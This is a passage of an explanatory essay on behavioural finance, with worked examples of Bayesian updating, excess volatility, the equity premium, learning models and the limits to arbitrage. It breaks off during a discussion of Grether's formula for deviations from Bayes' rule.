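# How behavioural finance models investors who misjudge evidence and investors who choose against expected utility

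## What a rational investor is, and which market facts the model fails to explain

Behavioural finance is the branch of financial economics that explains prices, trading and investors' choices with assumptions drawn from psychology. It took shape in the 1980s in opposition to traditional finance, whose models contain only rational investors. In those models, rationality concerns only how investors revise their beliefs when news arrives and how they choose given those beliefs, so a rational investor may still be poor, ignorant or unlucky. Some behavioural models contain investors who revise their beliefs badly, others contain investors who choose badly, and a few contain investors who do both.

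### Two assumptions and one share

Barberis (2018), in *Psychology-based Models of Asset Prices and Trading Volume*, traces traditional finance to work of the 1950s and says it rests on two assumptions about individual psychology. The first is that people update their beliefs immediately and correctly when new information arrives, as Bayes' rule prescribes. The second is that, given their beliefs, they take the action with the highest expected utility. He and Richard Thaler had stated nearly the same pair in their 2003 survey of the field, where the second assumption was that choices are consistent with subjective expected utility (SEU), the theory Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage left the shape of utility open. The 2018 wording is slightly stricter, adding that utility comes from consumption and that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, which makes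 the investor averse to risk.

A small example shows what each assumption does. A share will gain 20 if the firm behind it is good and lose 24 if the firm is bad. An investor starts out thinking the two equally likely. Then good news about the firm comes out, of a kind that is 70% accurate: good firms produce it with probability 0.7 and bad firms with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the new belief:

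$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{news})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{news})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{news}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{news}\mid\text{bad})}$$

The prior odds are 1 to 1, the likelihood ratio of the news is 0.7/0.3, and so the posterior odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 0.7. (That this equals the accuracy of the news is an accident of the even prior. If only one firm in ten were good, the same news would lift the probability from 0.1 to about 0.21.)

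The choice comes next. In Savage's theory an act $f$ leads to a consequence $f(s)$ in each possible state of the world $s$, and the agent picks the act with the largest

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $p$ is the agent's own probability and $u$ the agent's own utility. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey a certain list of axioms chooses as if by this formula, whether or not the person has ever computed anything. In money, the share now offers 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 24 = 6.8. An investor who dislikes risk will not put everything into it, but over small sums a smooth utility curve is almost a straight line, so a positive expected gain always justifies at least a small stake. With logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000, the best number of shares is about 14.

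Two people might refuse to buy for different reasons. One ignores the news and stays at 0.5, where the share offers 10 − 12 = −2. Refusing is right given that belief, and the error lies in the failure to update. The other correctly updates to 0.7 but counts every unit of loss 2.25 times, which psychologists call loss aversion. For this person the share is worth 14 − 16.2 = −2.2, and a smaller stake does not help, since half a share is worth −1.1. This person's belief is correct, but their preferences violate the second assumption. In the traditional framework, utility depends on what a person can eventually consume, and today's position is not a special point below which money starts to count more than double. A broker's records would show no purchase by either person, and telling such cases apart is a difficulty throughout the field.

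### Rational expectations, the third assumption

An investor can follow Bayes' rule and SEU and still be wrong about the world. The 0.7 in the example depends on how accurate the investor thinks the news is. An investor who is convinced that such news is 90% accurate raises the probability to 0.9 and calculates an expected gain of 15.6. One who thinks it is no better than a coin toss leaves the probability at 0.5 and refuses to buy. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and chosen as Savage prescribes. They differ only in their model of how firms produce news, and at least one of those models is false.

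Rational expectations rules this out by further assuming that agents' probabilities match the process that actually generates events. Under this assumption, half of all firms really are good, good firms really do issue good news 70% of the time, and investors know it. Traditional models nearly always include the assumption, often implicitly, because "correct" updating can mean both applying Bayes' rule correctly and starting from correct probabilities. The distinction matters for the refusals to invest. An investor who ignores informative news and one who sincerely believes it to be uninformative end up with the same belief and the same empty portfolio, but only the first has broken Bayes' rule.

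Modellers had good reasons to want the extra assumption. Without it, almost any price can result from rational choice if investors start from a suitably odd prior, so the theory predicts very little. Shiller (2003), in *From Efficient Markets Theory to Behavioral Finance*, recalls the enthusiasm of the 1970s, when Robert Merton, Robert Lucas and Douglas Breeden each published theories that tied share prices to the rest of the economy through correct expectations. But any test of such a theory is a joint test of several assumptions. If the theory fails, investors may be updating their beliefs wrongly, choosing against expected utility or misunderstanding the economy, or the economist may just have picked the wrong utility function.

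### Fundamental value and excess volatility

Most of these tests use fundamental value as their benchmark. A share's fundamental value is the sum of the cash payments its owner can expect, each discounted for delay and risk. The expectations must use all available information correctly, and the discount rate must reflect preferences that a rational investor could hold. A price can therefore be wrong because investors' beliefs lead them to expect the wrong payments, or because their preferences lead them to apply the wrong discount rate.

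If the share in the example costs 100, it will end at 120 or 76. Ignoring delay and risk, its fundamental value is 98 before any news. Good news raises the value to 106.8, and bad news lowers it to 89.2. The news therefore moves the value by 8.8, while the final outcome is 22 above or below its average. A good forecast varies less than the outcome because the forecaster has incomplete information.

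Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes*, applied this principle to the American stock market as a whole. With hindsight one can compute, for each past year, the present value of the dividends that shares went on to pay. Call it $p^*$, and the actual price $p$. If $p$ is the best possible forecast of $p^*$, then the error $u = p^* - p$ cannot be correlated with $p$, since anyone who noticed the correlation could use it to forecast better. Variances of uncorrelated quantities add up:

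$$\operatorname{var}(p^*)=\operatorname{var}(p)+\operatorname{var}(u)$$

(In the example, 484 = 77.4 + 406.6.) So the price should vary no more than $p^*$ does. Shiller took the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, corrected it for inflation and long-run growth, and found a standard deviation of 50.12 for the price against 8.968 for $p^*$. For the thirty shares of the Dow Jones average from 1928 to 1979, he found 355.9 against 26.80. Across all his comparisons, volatility was between five and thirteen times too high. Even the Great Depression hardly affects $p^*$, because real dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were 10 to 25% below their growth path in only four of those years.

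Shiller considered two ways to reconcile the observed swings in stock prices with the rational model, and doubted both. The first is that the discount rate varies, but even by his most lenient estimate, the real rate would have had to range from about −4% to 13.5% to produce those swings. The second is that investors feared disasters that never came, which he called an "academic" explanation because nobody can observe the fears. Both explanations have since become respectable. The leading rational accounts that Barberis lists include one in which investors revise the probability of a rare economic disaster, one in which they face slowly changing long-run risks, one in which their risk aversion rises and falls, and one in which they learn about the economy over time.

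The early objections were more statistical. Shiller had assumed that dividends fluctuate around a steady trend. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton replied in 1986 that they need not, because managers deliberately smooth them, so a price can look too volatile in a finite sample even when nothing is wrong with it. Later tests dropped the assumption of a trend. In one cited in Shiller's survey, Kenneth West compared surprises in prices with surprises in forecast dividends, and still found that the variance of the price surprises was four to twenty times its upper limit. Shiller also notes there that the result applies to the market as a whole. Differences in valuation between firms are much easier to justify. One group of researchers attributed 75 to 80% of the variation across firms in book-to-market ratios (the accounting value of a firm relative to its market price) to differences in later profits.

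### Predictable returns

If prices swing too far and then come back, the reversal should be visible in later data. Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, looked for it in American data from 1871 to 1987. The ratio of dividends to price explained only 3.9% of the variance of real returns over the next year, but 26.6% over the next ten. The ratio of thirty-year average earnings to price explained 56.6% over ten years. High prices relative to dividends or earnings preceded low returns. They argued that this predictability and the excess volatility are a single phenomenon. The ratio of price to dividends has tended to return to its usual range, so when it is high, either dividends must grow unusually fast or prices must fall or rise unusually slowly. If high prices reflected rational forecasts of dividends, unusually fast dividend growth would follow.

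The dividend-price ratio has returned to its historical average mostly through changes in prices rather than dividends. Campbell and Shiller (2001), in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, followed the ratio from each year until it next crossed that average. The starting ratio explained 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth over those periods and 63% of the variation in price growth. The ratio is still a poor tool for timing the market. Campbell and Shiller warned the Federal Reserve Board in December 1996 that the outlook for shares was bad, but by early 2001 prices were 80% higher in real terms. The evidence is also weaker than the long sample suggests, because 117 years contain only eleven non-overlapping ten-year periods.

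*There is No Excess Volatility Puzzle* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2024) challenges the whole finding of excess volatility again. It explains American share prices from 1929 to 2023 using only changing expectations of dividends, discounted at a constant rate. Investors in the model receive news about the long-run ratio of dividends to total consumption. If the discount rate is low, distant dividends make up much of a share's value, so small pieces of such news move the price a great deal. The dispute therefore depends on what ratio of prices to dividends is normal, which is hard to determine. Prices were 20 or 25 times dividends early in the period and 45 or 50 times recently. The model removes the puzzle only if the recent ratio is treated as normal, rather than the earlier one.

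This is a serious challenge, but it establishes less than its title suggests. The model fits prices exactly, because Atkeson and colleagues work backwards from prices to the news that investors must have received. They check that this news was unforecastable, as real news has to be, and find that it was. But they only infer that investors actually held these expectations. Their first version answered Shiller's question with "No"; a revised abstract changed this to "not necessarily", which seems about right. Volatility is evidence against the simplest rational model, but weaker evidence against investor rationality in general.

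### The equity premium

Shares have also returned far more than safe assets. *The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) reports that from 1889 to 1978, American shares returned 6.98% a year after inflation, while short-term, nearly riskless debt returned 0.80%. The difference of 6.18 percentage points is called the equity premium. Some premium is expected because shares are risky, but its size is a puzzle.

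Mehra and Prescott built an economy with one representative household, which lives on the dividends of a single productive unit. Its utility has a constant degree of relative risk aversion, $\alpha$. What makes shares risky for such a household is that they pay badly when consumption is low, and consumption barely moves: its growth averaged 1.83% a year with a standard deviation of 3.57%. If growth is roughly lognormal and independent from year to year, then approximately

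$$\text{premium}\approx\alpha\sigma^2,\qquad \text{riskless rate}\approx-\ln\beta+\alpha\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of consumption growth and $\beta$ measures the household's patience. With $\alpha$ at 2.5 and a perfectly patient household, the premium is about 0.3% and the riskless rate about 4%. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 lifts the premium only to 1.3%, while the riskless rate climbs above 10%. The household expects to be richer later, values extra consumption then much less than consumption now, and would borrow heavily unless interest rates were high enough to stop it. So high risk aversion, the obvious remedy, spoils the other half of the fit. Mehra and Prescott allowed $\alpha$ to go as high as 10, kept only the cases with a riskless rate between zero and 4%, and found a largest possible premium of 0.35%.

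They expected that a model with some friction, such as transaction costs or limits on borrowing, would explain the puzzle, and did not conclude that investors are irrational. Prescott and Ellen McGrattan later measured the gap differently in *Average debt and equity returns*. When they allow for taxes, regulation and the cost of holding a diversified portfolio, and compare shares with long-term instead of short-term debt, the peacetime gap falls below one percentage point, with shares returning somewhat under 5% and debt almost 4%.

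Even so, the raw premium persists in longer data. Barberis puts it at over 5% a year for the past century, while the simple rational model with plausible risk aversion predicts less than 0.5%. He notes that the puzzle now gets less attention, possibly because economists find the existing explanations good enough, think the premium has shrunk, or have run out of ideas.

### Momentum, reversal and drift

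The remaining puzzles concern why some shares earn more on average than others. The standard rational account is the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a share's average return depends only on its beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market. Contrary to the model, shares with higher betas have not earned more on average, and several characteristics that the model treats as irrelevant do forecast returns. For instance, shares in small firms have earned more than shares in large ones, and shares that are cheap relative to earnings or book value have earned more than expensive ones.

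Three patterns matter most for what follows because they look like the result of investors revising their beliefs wrongly. The first is medium-term momentum. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) sorted shares by their returns over six months, and the exceptional winners beat the exceptional losers by 12% over the next year, according to Shiller's summary. The second is a reversal over longer periods. Using data from 1926 to 1982, Werner De Bondt and Thaler found in 1985 that shares in the top tenth over three years tended to do poorly over the next three, while those in the bottom tenth tended to do well. The third is post-earnings-announcement drift. When a firm announces better earnings than people expected, its share price jumps that day, as it should, but then keeps rising for weeks.

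In the earlier example, good news should raise the price from 98 to 106.8 at once. If the price rises to 102 and then climbs slowly to 106.8, it has underreacted. If it jumps to 115 and then falls back, it has overreacted. Momentum and drift resemble underreaction, while long-term reversal resembles overreaction, so a theory that simply makes investors too slow, or simply too excitable, will fail to explain one of these patterns. Barberis describes the search for a simple model that produces both as a long-standing challenge.

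Reversal is the weakest evidence of the three, because it may not be a sign of overreaction. Jegadeesh and Titman pointed out that other researchers had traced it to the greater risk of past losers and to the tendency of small firms to earn more. They also noted that long-term losers outperformed only in Januaries, a pattern that the correction of mistaken beliefs would not obviously produce. Drift is harder to explain as a reward for risk, since a firm that has just reported good earnings has no obvious reason to be riskier for the next few weeks.

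### How the field formed

None of this would have produced a new field by itself, because economists had an answer to claims that investors are irrational. They argued that if irrational traders push a price away from fundamental value, rational traders will profit by trading against them, which pushes the price back. Barberis thinks this argument held back the subject for years. It weakened in the 1990s, when several economists worked out the limits to arbitrage, meaning the risks and costs that stop rational traders from correcting a wrong price. By then, economists had also found many facts that the rational model could not explain. Shiller and Thaler began a series of behavioural finance conferences at the National Bureau of Economic Research in 1991, and the boom in technology shares at the end of the decade brought the subject a much wider audience.

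Economists also needed an alternative to the rational investor, and psychologists had already developed one. In the 1970s and 1980s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others ran experiments on how people estimate probabilities and choose between gambles. Psychologists called the subject "judgment and decision-making", and the two parts of the name correspond to the two assumptions about the rational investor. Judgment covers how people form beliefs, and decision-making covers how they act on them.

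## The case that investors are rational but lack knowledge

Many economists have studied the same anomalies and still assume that investors are rational. They make three main arguments. Investors may still be learning how the economy works. The risks they face, or their willingness to bear them, may change over time. And investors who make mistakes should lose money to those who don't, until the mistakes no longer affect prices. The first argument is the hardest for behavioural finance to answer, because its proponents accept nearly all of the facts and dispute only the conclusion that investors are irrational.

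Traditional models assume that investors know the probabilities that govern the economy. In his Nobel Prize essay, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Hansen (2014) contrasts these investors inside the model with the econometrician outside it, who has to estimate the probabilities and may doubt that the model is right at all. The usual justification for rational expectations is that, by the law of large numbers, a long enough history reveals any parameter that stays fixed. But real investors may not have a long enough history, and the parameter may not stay fixed. A rational agent who does not know how the economy works and must learn it from data faces structural uncertainty.

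### An investor who cannot tell whether the mean has shifted

Brav and Heaton (2002), in *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, compared behavioural theories with theories in which investors process data perfectly but do not know the structure of the economy. In behavioural theories, investors may know the structure but process the data badly. Brav and Heaton found that the two kinds of theory are hard to tell apart because their mathematics and predictions are so similar.

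A small example shows why. A firm earned about 10 a year for eight years and then 16 in each of the last two. If its average earning power has never changed, the two good years were luck, and the best forecast for next year is the average of all ten years, 11.2. If earning power shifted two years ago, the old data are worthless and the best forecast is 16. An investor who does not know which is true uses Bayes' rule to find the probability $q$ of a shift, and then forecasts

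$$(1-q)\times 11.2+q\times 16.$$

With $q$ at 0.5, the forecast is 13.6, and each of the two recent years has a weight of 0.3 and each of the eight older years a weight of 0.05. A second investor is certain that earning power never changes but finds recent results six times as vivid as old ones. This investor uses the same weights and pays the same price for the share, but is making an error that psychologists have often described, whereas the first investor is a perfect Bayesian.

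The Bayesian's forecasts also look wrong afterwards. If earning power had not changed, 13.6 was too high, and the share price will fall as ordinary results come in. If earning power had risen, 13.6 was too low. A third year at 16 might then raise $q$ to 0.8 and the forecast to about 15.1, so the price would rise even though results were no better than in the previous two years. An economist who later sorts firms by whether their earning power had risen will find overreaction in one group and underreaction in the other, although the same rational investor priced both.

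But the two errors in the example are the same size, 2.4 in each direction. If half of all such firms have changed, the errors cancel, and nobody could have made money by betting against the investor. This cancellation is the main difficulty for the learning account. *Innovation, Creative Destruction, and the Cross-Section*, a paper on why cheap and profitable firms earn high returns, shows that learning can produce such patterns by chance in small samples. When investors' priors are centred on the truth, however, tests on the simulated histories reject market efficiency at the 5% level only about 5% of the time, as they should. Ignorance makes errors predictable on average only if investors also started with beliefs that were wrong in a particular direction.

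### Slow learning about the long run

A defender can reply that history happens only once, so reasonable beliefs may be wrong for a long time. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, made this case for professional forecasters, whose errors are predictable in ways that seem to rule out rationality. One standard test regresses the forecast error on the latest revision. A positive coefficient means underreaction, so forecasters who raise their forecast tend not to raise it enough. For American short-term interest rates, the coefficients are 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 at horizons of one, two and three quarters.

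Farmer and colleagues replaced the forecasters with simulated Bayesians. In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a part whose changes are permanent and a part whose changes fade. The forecasters must learn how large the permanent changes are and how slowly the others fade. Forecasters who initially believe that most changes fade quickly will expect a rise in rates to reverse, and will revise their long-run forecasts too little. In 500 simulated histories of 275 quarters each, their average coefficients were 0.18, 0.32 and 0.41. Forecasters whose initial beliefs were centred on the truth had an average coefficient of 0.01. Those who initially expected too much persistence overreacted, with coefficients of about −0.5.

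Learning is slow because quarterly movements contain little information about the distant future, and because the same evidence fits two explanations. If rates stay high for longer than expected, either the permanent part is larger or the temporary part fades more slowly than forecasters thought. After almost 70 years of data, the simulated forecasters were still far from the truth. They also could not use their past errors to improve their forecasts, since they had already made the best use of each new number by applying Bayes' rule.

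The defence therefore depends on whether the initial beliefs were reasonable. Farmer and colleagues searched for the beliefs that best reproduced the anomalies, which would be a serious weakness if the result were bizarre, but the beliefs they found are plausible. They cover a wide range of possibilities and give little weight in 1951 to large permanent movements in interest rates, which makes sense for a country that had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard. A forecaster who started with no opinion would have done hardly any better. This account seems convincing for interest rates but is less promising for anything that repeats often, because, as Farmer and colleagues note, people learn regular patterns quickly.

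Other models apply the same idea to share prices. In Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, investors maximise utility given their beliefs but do not know how dividends translate into prices, because they do not know what other investors want or believe. They learn about the growth of prices from past prices. In the simplest version, with investors who are indifferent to risk, the price-dividend ratio is

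$$\frac{P_t}{D_t}=\frac{\delta a}{1-\delta\beta_t},$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor, $a$ is dividend growth and $\beta_t$ is the growth that investors expect in prices. Small changes in $\beta_t$ matter a great deal. With $\delta$ at 0.95 and $a$ at 1.02, investors who expect prices to grow by 2% a year pay 31 times dividends, while investors who expect 3% pay 45 times. The move from one to the other is itself a price rise of 44%, which investors observe and learn from, and so expectations rise again. Eventually prices grow more slowly than investors had come to expect, and the process runs in reverse.

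With moderate risk aversion, the model matches the volatility of American returns and the predictability of returns over five years, but it produces at most half of the equity premium. A formal test rejects the model unless the premium is left out. Adam and colleagues describe their investors as "internally rational", and report that the data would not have led such investors to reject their beliefs. This standard is weaker than rational expectations, but arguably fairer.

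Some models are only nearly Bayesian. *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices* (Nagel, 2026) reviews research in which people update much as Bayes' rule prescribes but give extra weight to events in their own lifetimes. In *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* (Nagel and Xu, 2019), the economy's growth varies randomly around a fixed average, which investors never quite learn because they gradually forget old data. After a run of bad years they become pessimistic about growth and pay low prices, and returns are then high on average. Investors do not foresee these high returns, and the premium they expect is almost constant. *The Cross-section of Subjective Expectations* (Delao, Han and Myers, 2025) uses professional forecasts to compare firms and reports a similar pattern. Shares with high price-earnings ratios had low expected returns and forecasts of earnings growth that proved too high,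 and the timing fitted gradual learning about average growth better than excitement over the latest results.

These models fit more of the evidence, but they do so by relaxing the assumption that investors are fully rational. An investor who forgets relevant data, or who discounts events before their birth more than the economy's instability justifies, departs from Bayes' rule, even if the formulas look almost the same as those for Bayesian learning.

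### Uneven reactions to earnings

Learning can also explain reactions that look inconsistent within a single day. Share prices respond strongly to small earnings surprises, but when a surprise is already large, each further increase has only a weak effect. *Huge If True* (Graeber, Roth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bayesian might react in the same way, although the pattern looks like overreaction to trivial news and underreaction to important news.

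In their model an earnings surprise $s$ should move the share price by $r=\beta s$, where the multiplier $\beta$ depends on how long the extra earnings will last, how fast they will grow and how risky they are. Investors know roughly how much share prices move on such days, but not the multiplier. If a firm beats forecasts by an enormous amount, a normal multiplier would imply an implausible jump in value, so the investor concludes that the multiplier is probably small. The size of the news therefore also reveals how seriously to take it. For one fairly high level of uncertainty, measuring both quantities in units of a typical return, the best response is

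$$\hat r(s)=\frac{1.25\,s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

An investor who knew the multiplier to be 1 would respond to a surprise of 0.1 with a return of 0.1, and to a surprise of 5 with a return of 5. An investor who is uncertain about the multiplier responds with returns of about 0.12 and 1.2. Greater uncertainty makes this S-shaped curve steeper for small surprises and flatter for large ones. If hard problems merely made people sluggish, the response would weaken for surprises of every size, so this prediction helps distinguish the two explanations.

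Graeber and colleagues ran the experiment in December 2024 with a final sample of 896 American adults who had trading accounts. Each person read short articles about five real firms that were to report earnings within days. The share prices and analysts' forecasts were real, but the experimenters drew the earnings at random, so that they beat or missed the forecasts by between 0.01% and 1% of the share price. Participants predicted each share's return on the day of the report and could win $50 for accuracy if the firm's real earnings came out close to the invented figure. Half of the participants also had to read irrelevant company history and answer within 40 seconds.

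The history and the time limit made the same news harder to value. Over the whole range of surprises, they lowered the response to each percentage point of surprise by about a quarter, from 2.37 to 1.82 times the return that each participant associated with an ordinary beat or miss. For the smallest surprises, the response rose from 40.00 to 48.84 times that return.

Graeber and colleagues then examined 224,350 earnings announcements by more than 7,500 American firms from 1984 to 2023. They measured uncertainty about the multiplier by how widely market values differed among similar firms with the same accounting figures. On average, an increase in the earnings surprise of 0.1% of the share price was associated with a five-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. This response was 0.029 points weaker for firms whose valuation uncertainty was one standard deviation greater. When surprises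 were within 0.23% of the share price, however, the response was 0.088 points stronger for firms with that much more uncertainty.

The experiment is the better evidence, since random assignment rules out other differences between the groups. The market effect is modest, adding about 7% to the response to small surprises. It comes mostly from comparisons between industries, does not appear among loss-making firms, and reverses among the smallest firms. Neither result shows that the reactions were optimal. If they were, valuation uncertainty should not predict any later correction in prices. Graeber and colleagues found no such correction over the following weeks, but their confidence interval includes a complete reversal of the initial effect.

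Ordinary post-earnings-announcement drift was still present and large. An earnings surprise bigger by 0.1% of the share price predicted a further 0.112 percentage points of return between the fifth and fifty-ninth trading days, more than half the average response in the first five. Ray Ball and Philip Brown documented drift in 1968, and firms report every quarter, so investors have had thousands of chances to learn that they respond too little. Structural uncertainty may explain the peculiar shape of the response, but does not easily explain why the average response remains too small.

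### Changing risk and changing risk aversion

In the second argument, investors make no errors, even innocent ones. Suppose a share will pay 4 next year, its dividends grow at 2% a year, and investors require a return of 6%. Its price is 4/(0.06 − 0.02) = 100. If investors begin to require 7%, the price falls to 80 and the expected return rises by one percentage point. Low prices then predict high returns because investors require those returns. The rational models differ in why the required return changes.

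In John Campbell and John Cochrane's 1999 habit model, utility depends on how far consumption exceeds the level people have become used to, called habit. With consumption $C$, habit $X$ and a curvature parameter $\gamma$, relative risk aversion is $\gamma C/(C-X)$. If $\gamma$ is 2, consumption is 100 and habit is 90, risk aversion is 20. A recession that lowers consumption to 95 raises risk aversion to 38, so share prices fall and expected returns rise.

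Long-run risk models, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron introduced in 2004, keep risk aversion constant and change the risk that investors face. In these models, consumption growth contains a small component that persists for years, and uncertainty about growth rises and falls. Investors especially dislike bad news about the distant future. When uncertainty rises, they require higher returns to hold shares, so prices fall and later returns are higher on average.

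Disaster models rely on rare economic collapses, an idea Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988. Critics complained that nobody can observe investors' fear of such collapses. In 2006, Robert Barro answered them by using twentieth-century disasters across many countries to estimate a probability of about 1.7% a year. In later versions, the probability varies. When it rises, prices fall, and investors then earn high returns in years without a disaster.

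The arguments from learning and from risk are compatible. *Dividend Dynamics, Learning, and Expected Stock Index Returns* (Jagannathan and Liu, 2015) puts investors who are learning about dividends into a long-run risk model. The model predicted between 25.3% and 27.1% of the variation in annual American share returns from 1975 to 2016, using only earlier data for each prediction, and learning accounted for about half of this. This is a strong result because annual returns are hard to forecast.

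However, economists cannot directly observe habit, the long-run component of growth or the probability of disaster, and often infer them from the prices they are trying to explain. Disputes about whether prices are excessively volatile arise for a similar reason. In *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) show that estimates of how far prices stray from fundamental value depend almost entirely on the researcher's forecast of long-run returns. Even if researchers agreed on a forecast, they would still not know whether investors had required those returns or had misjudged the future.

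### Whether arbitrage removes errors

The third argument is that some investors are irrational but that this doesn't matter. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version in a 1953 essay on exchange rates. He argued that irrational traders should eventually disappear, because speculators who drive a price away from its proper level must on average buy when it is high and sell when it is low, so they lose money until they run out of capital.

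Barberis and Thaler, in their 2003 survey, accepted that rational traders would quickly take any attractive opportunity, but denied that a wrong price always creates one. In their example, shares in the car maker Ford are worth 20, but pessimism among irrational investors, or "noise traders", has pushed the price down to 15. In the textbook account, arbitrageurs buy Ford and protect themselves by selling short a similar share, such as General Motors, but this trade can go wrong in several ways. (To sell short is to borrow a share and sell it, in the hope of buying it back more cheaply.)

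The arbitrageur faces fundamental risk, because Ford may announce bad news the day after he buys. The short position in General Motors protects him against bad news about the whole car industry, but not against a fault in Ford's engines. General Motors may also be underpriced, if the pessimism extends to all car makers. A very large number of traders could share the risk by each taking a tiny position, but finding and understanding a mispricing takes work, and a tiny position seldom earns enough to justify it.

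Noise-trader risk is the danger that the people who pushed the price to 15 will push it to 10. An arbitrageur who could wait forever could ignore this risk, but most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money and borrow more. Suppose a fund has 1 million from clients, borrows another million and puts all of it into Ford at 15. If the price falls to 10, the holding is worth 1.33 million, and only a third of the clients' money is left after the debt. The investment is now more attractive, since a share worth 20 costs 10. But the clients see that the manager has lost two-thirds of their money and withdraw, while the lender demands repayment. The fund has to sell at 10, and its selling lowers the price further. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in 1997. Arbitrageurs who foresee it will take smaller positions from the start. Short sellers also face the risk that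 the owner of the borrowed shares will ask for them back, which can happen at any time.

The arbitrageur also pays commissions, gets a worse price on a large order and pays a fee to borrow shares. The fee is usually small, but it can become very high for the very shares that many people think are overpriced, and some shares cannot be borrowed. Many pension funds and mutual funds are not allowed to sell short.

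Friedman's claim that irrational investors must lose money is also doubtful. In 1990 Bradford De Long, Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders can make an asset so risky that rational investors hold less of it. Overoptimistic noise traders then hold more of the asset and may earn higher average returns for bearing the risk they created.

It is usually impossible to prove that a price is wrong, because nobody knows the fundamental value. Royal Dutch and Shell were a rare exception. In 1907 the two companies agreed to merge their interests on a 60:40 basis while remaining separately listed. Since Royal Dutch received 60% of the cash flows and Shell 40%, Royal Dutch's total market value should have been 1.5 times Shell's. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora reported in 1999 that Royal Dutch had at times been 35% too cheap by this measure and at other times 15% too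 expensive. Fundamental risk was small, because each share was an almost perfect substitute for the other, and both were easy to borrow. The remaining risk was noise-trader risk. According to Roger Lowenstein's history of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the fund bet on the gap closing in 1997, when it was 8 to 10%. By the autumn of 1998 the gap was about 22%, and the fund, which urgently needed cash after losses elsewhere, had to abandon the trade. The prices finally reached the right ratio in 2001.

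Large mispricings are compatible with the fact, often cited by defenders of efficient markets, that professional fund managers rarely beat the market. If prices are right, no one can earn extra returns without extra risk, but the same can be true when prices are wrong. The price of Royal Dutch was plainly wrong for years and still offered no safe profit. *Beliefs and Stock Market Fluctuations* (Thesmar and Verner, 2026) describes evidence from seven decades that fits a mixture of naive investors, who extrapolate past returns, and sophisticated investors, who are close to rational.

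The limits to arbitrage show that errors can survive in prices, but they do not show that any particular anomaly is an error. Brav and Heaton add another limit, which is that arbitrageurs must learn what causes an anomaly. An arbitrageur who notices that a group of shares has done unusually well does not know whether other investors have mispriced them or they carry a risk that has not yet shown itself. Before committing money, the arbitrageur and the clients who supply it must be able to reject the rational explanations. So even if irrational investors cause an anomaly, it may persist until rational investors have learned enough to be confident that it is mispricing.

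### Fama's demand for a rejectable alternative

Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with efficient markets, observed in *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance* (1998) that researchers had found apparent underreaction about as often as apparent overreaction. This is roughly what one would expect if investors are rational and anomalies are partly accidents. He added that many long-term anomalies shrink or vanish under a different but equally reasonable statistical method. He also objected that behavioural economists tested efficiency without specifying an alternative. If they can call any continuation of returns underreaction and any reversal overreaction, no pattern can count against them. He argued that economists should abandon market efficiency only for a specific theory of how prices form, one that could itself fail a test.

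Behavioural modellers accepted the demand, and in the same year two groups published models in which investors' specific psychological biases make returns continue over months and reverse over years. If a theory predicts when each will occur, finding both equally often is no longer a sign of chance. Fama replied that the models did well on the anomalies they were built to explain and badly on others. In 1999, Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein proposed that a behavioural theory should start from plausible assumptions about investors, explain the known facts simply and make new predictions that later tests confirm. Their theory, in which news spreads slowly among investors, implied that momentum should be stronger in the shares of firms that few analysts follow, and in 2000 they and Terence Lim found that it was.

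Fama's standard applies equally to rational explanations. An economist who can choose investors' initial beliefs, or the probability of disaster, after looking at prices can fit almost anything, and two of the main assumptions in the models above can be chosen this way. The work of Graeber and colleagues meets the standard better. They registered their experiment in advance, and their model implied that when valuation is harder, people should respond more to small surprises and less to large ones. A weaker response to both would have counted against the model.

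## How people depart from Bayes' rule, and how this is written as a formula

Economists can rarely tell what an investor ought to have believed, so most evidence on how people misread news comes from experiments in which the experimenter knows the right answer. The psychologist Ward Edwards made one design famous in the 1960s. One urn holds 700 blue chips and 300 green ones, and a second holds 300 blue and 700 green. The experimenter chooses an urn by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips from it, putting each chip back before drawing the next. Eight are blue and four are green. The participant is then asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly blue urn.

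Most people say between 0.7 and 0.8, which moves in the right direction but falls well short of the correct answer, 0.97. Each blue chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each green chip divides them by 7/3, so the greens cancel four of the blues, and the other four blues give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1.

### Two exponents

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a way to measure such errors. He took the odds form of Bayes' rule and gave each of its two parts an exponent. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a piece of evidence $s$,

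$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)}=\left(\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right)^{\alpha}\times\left(\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s\mid B)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

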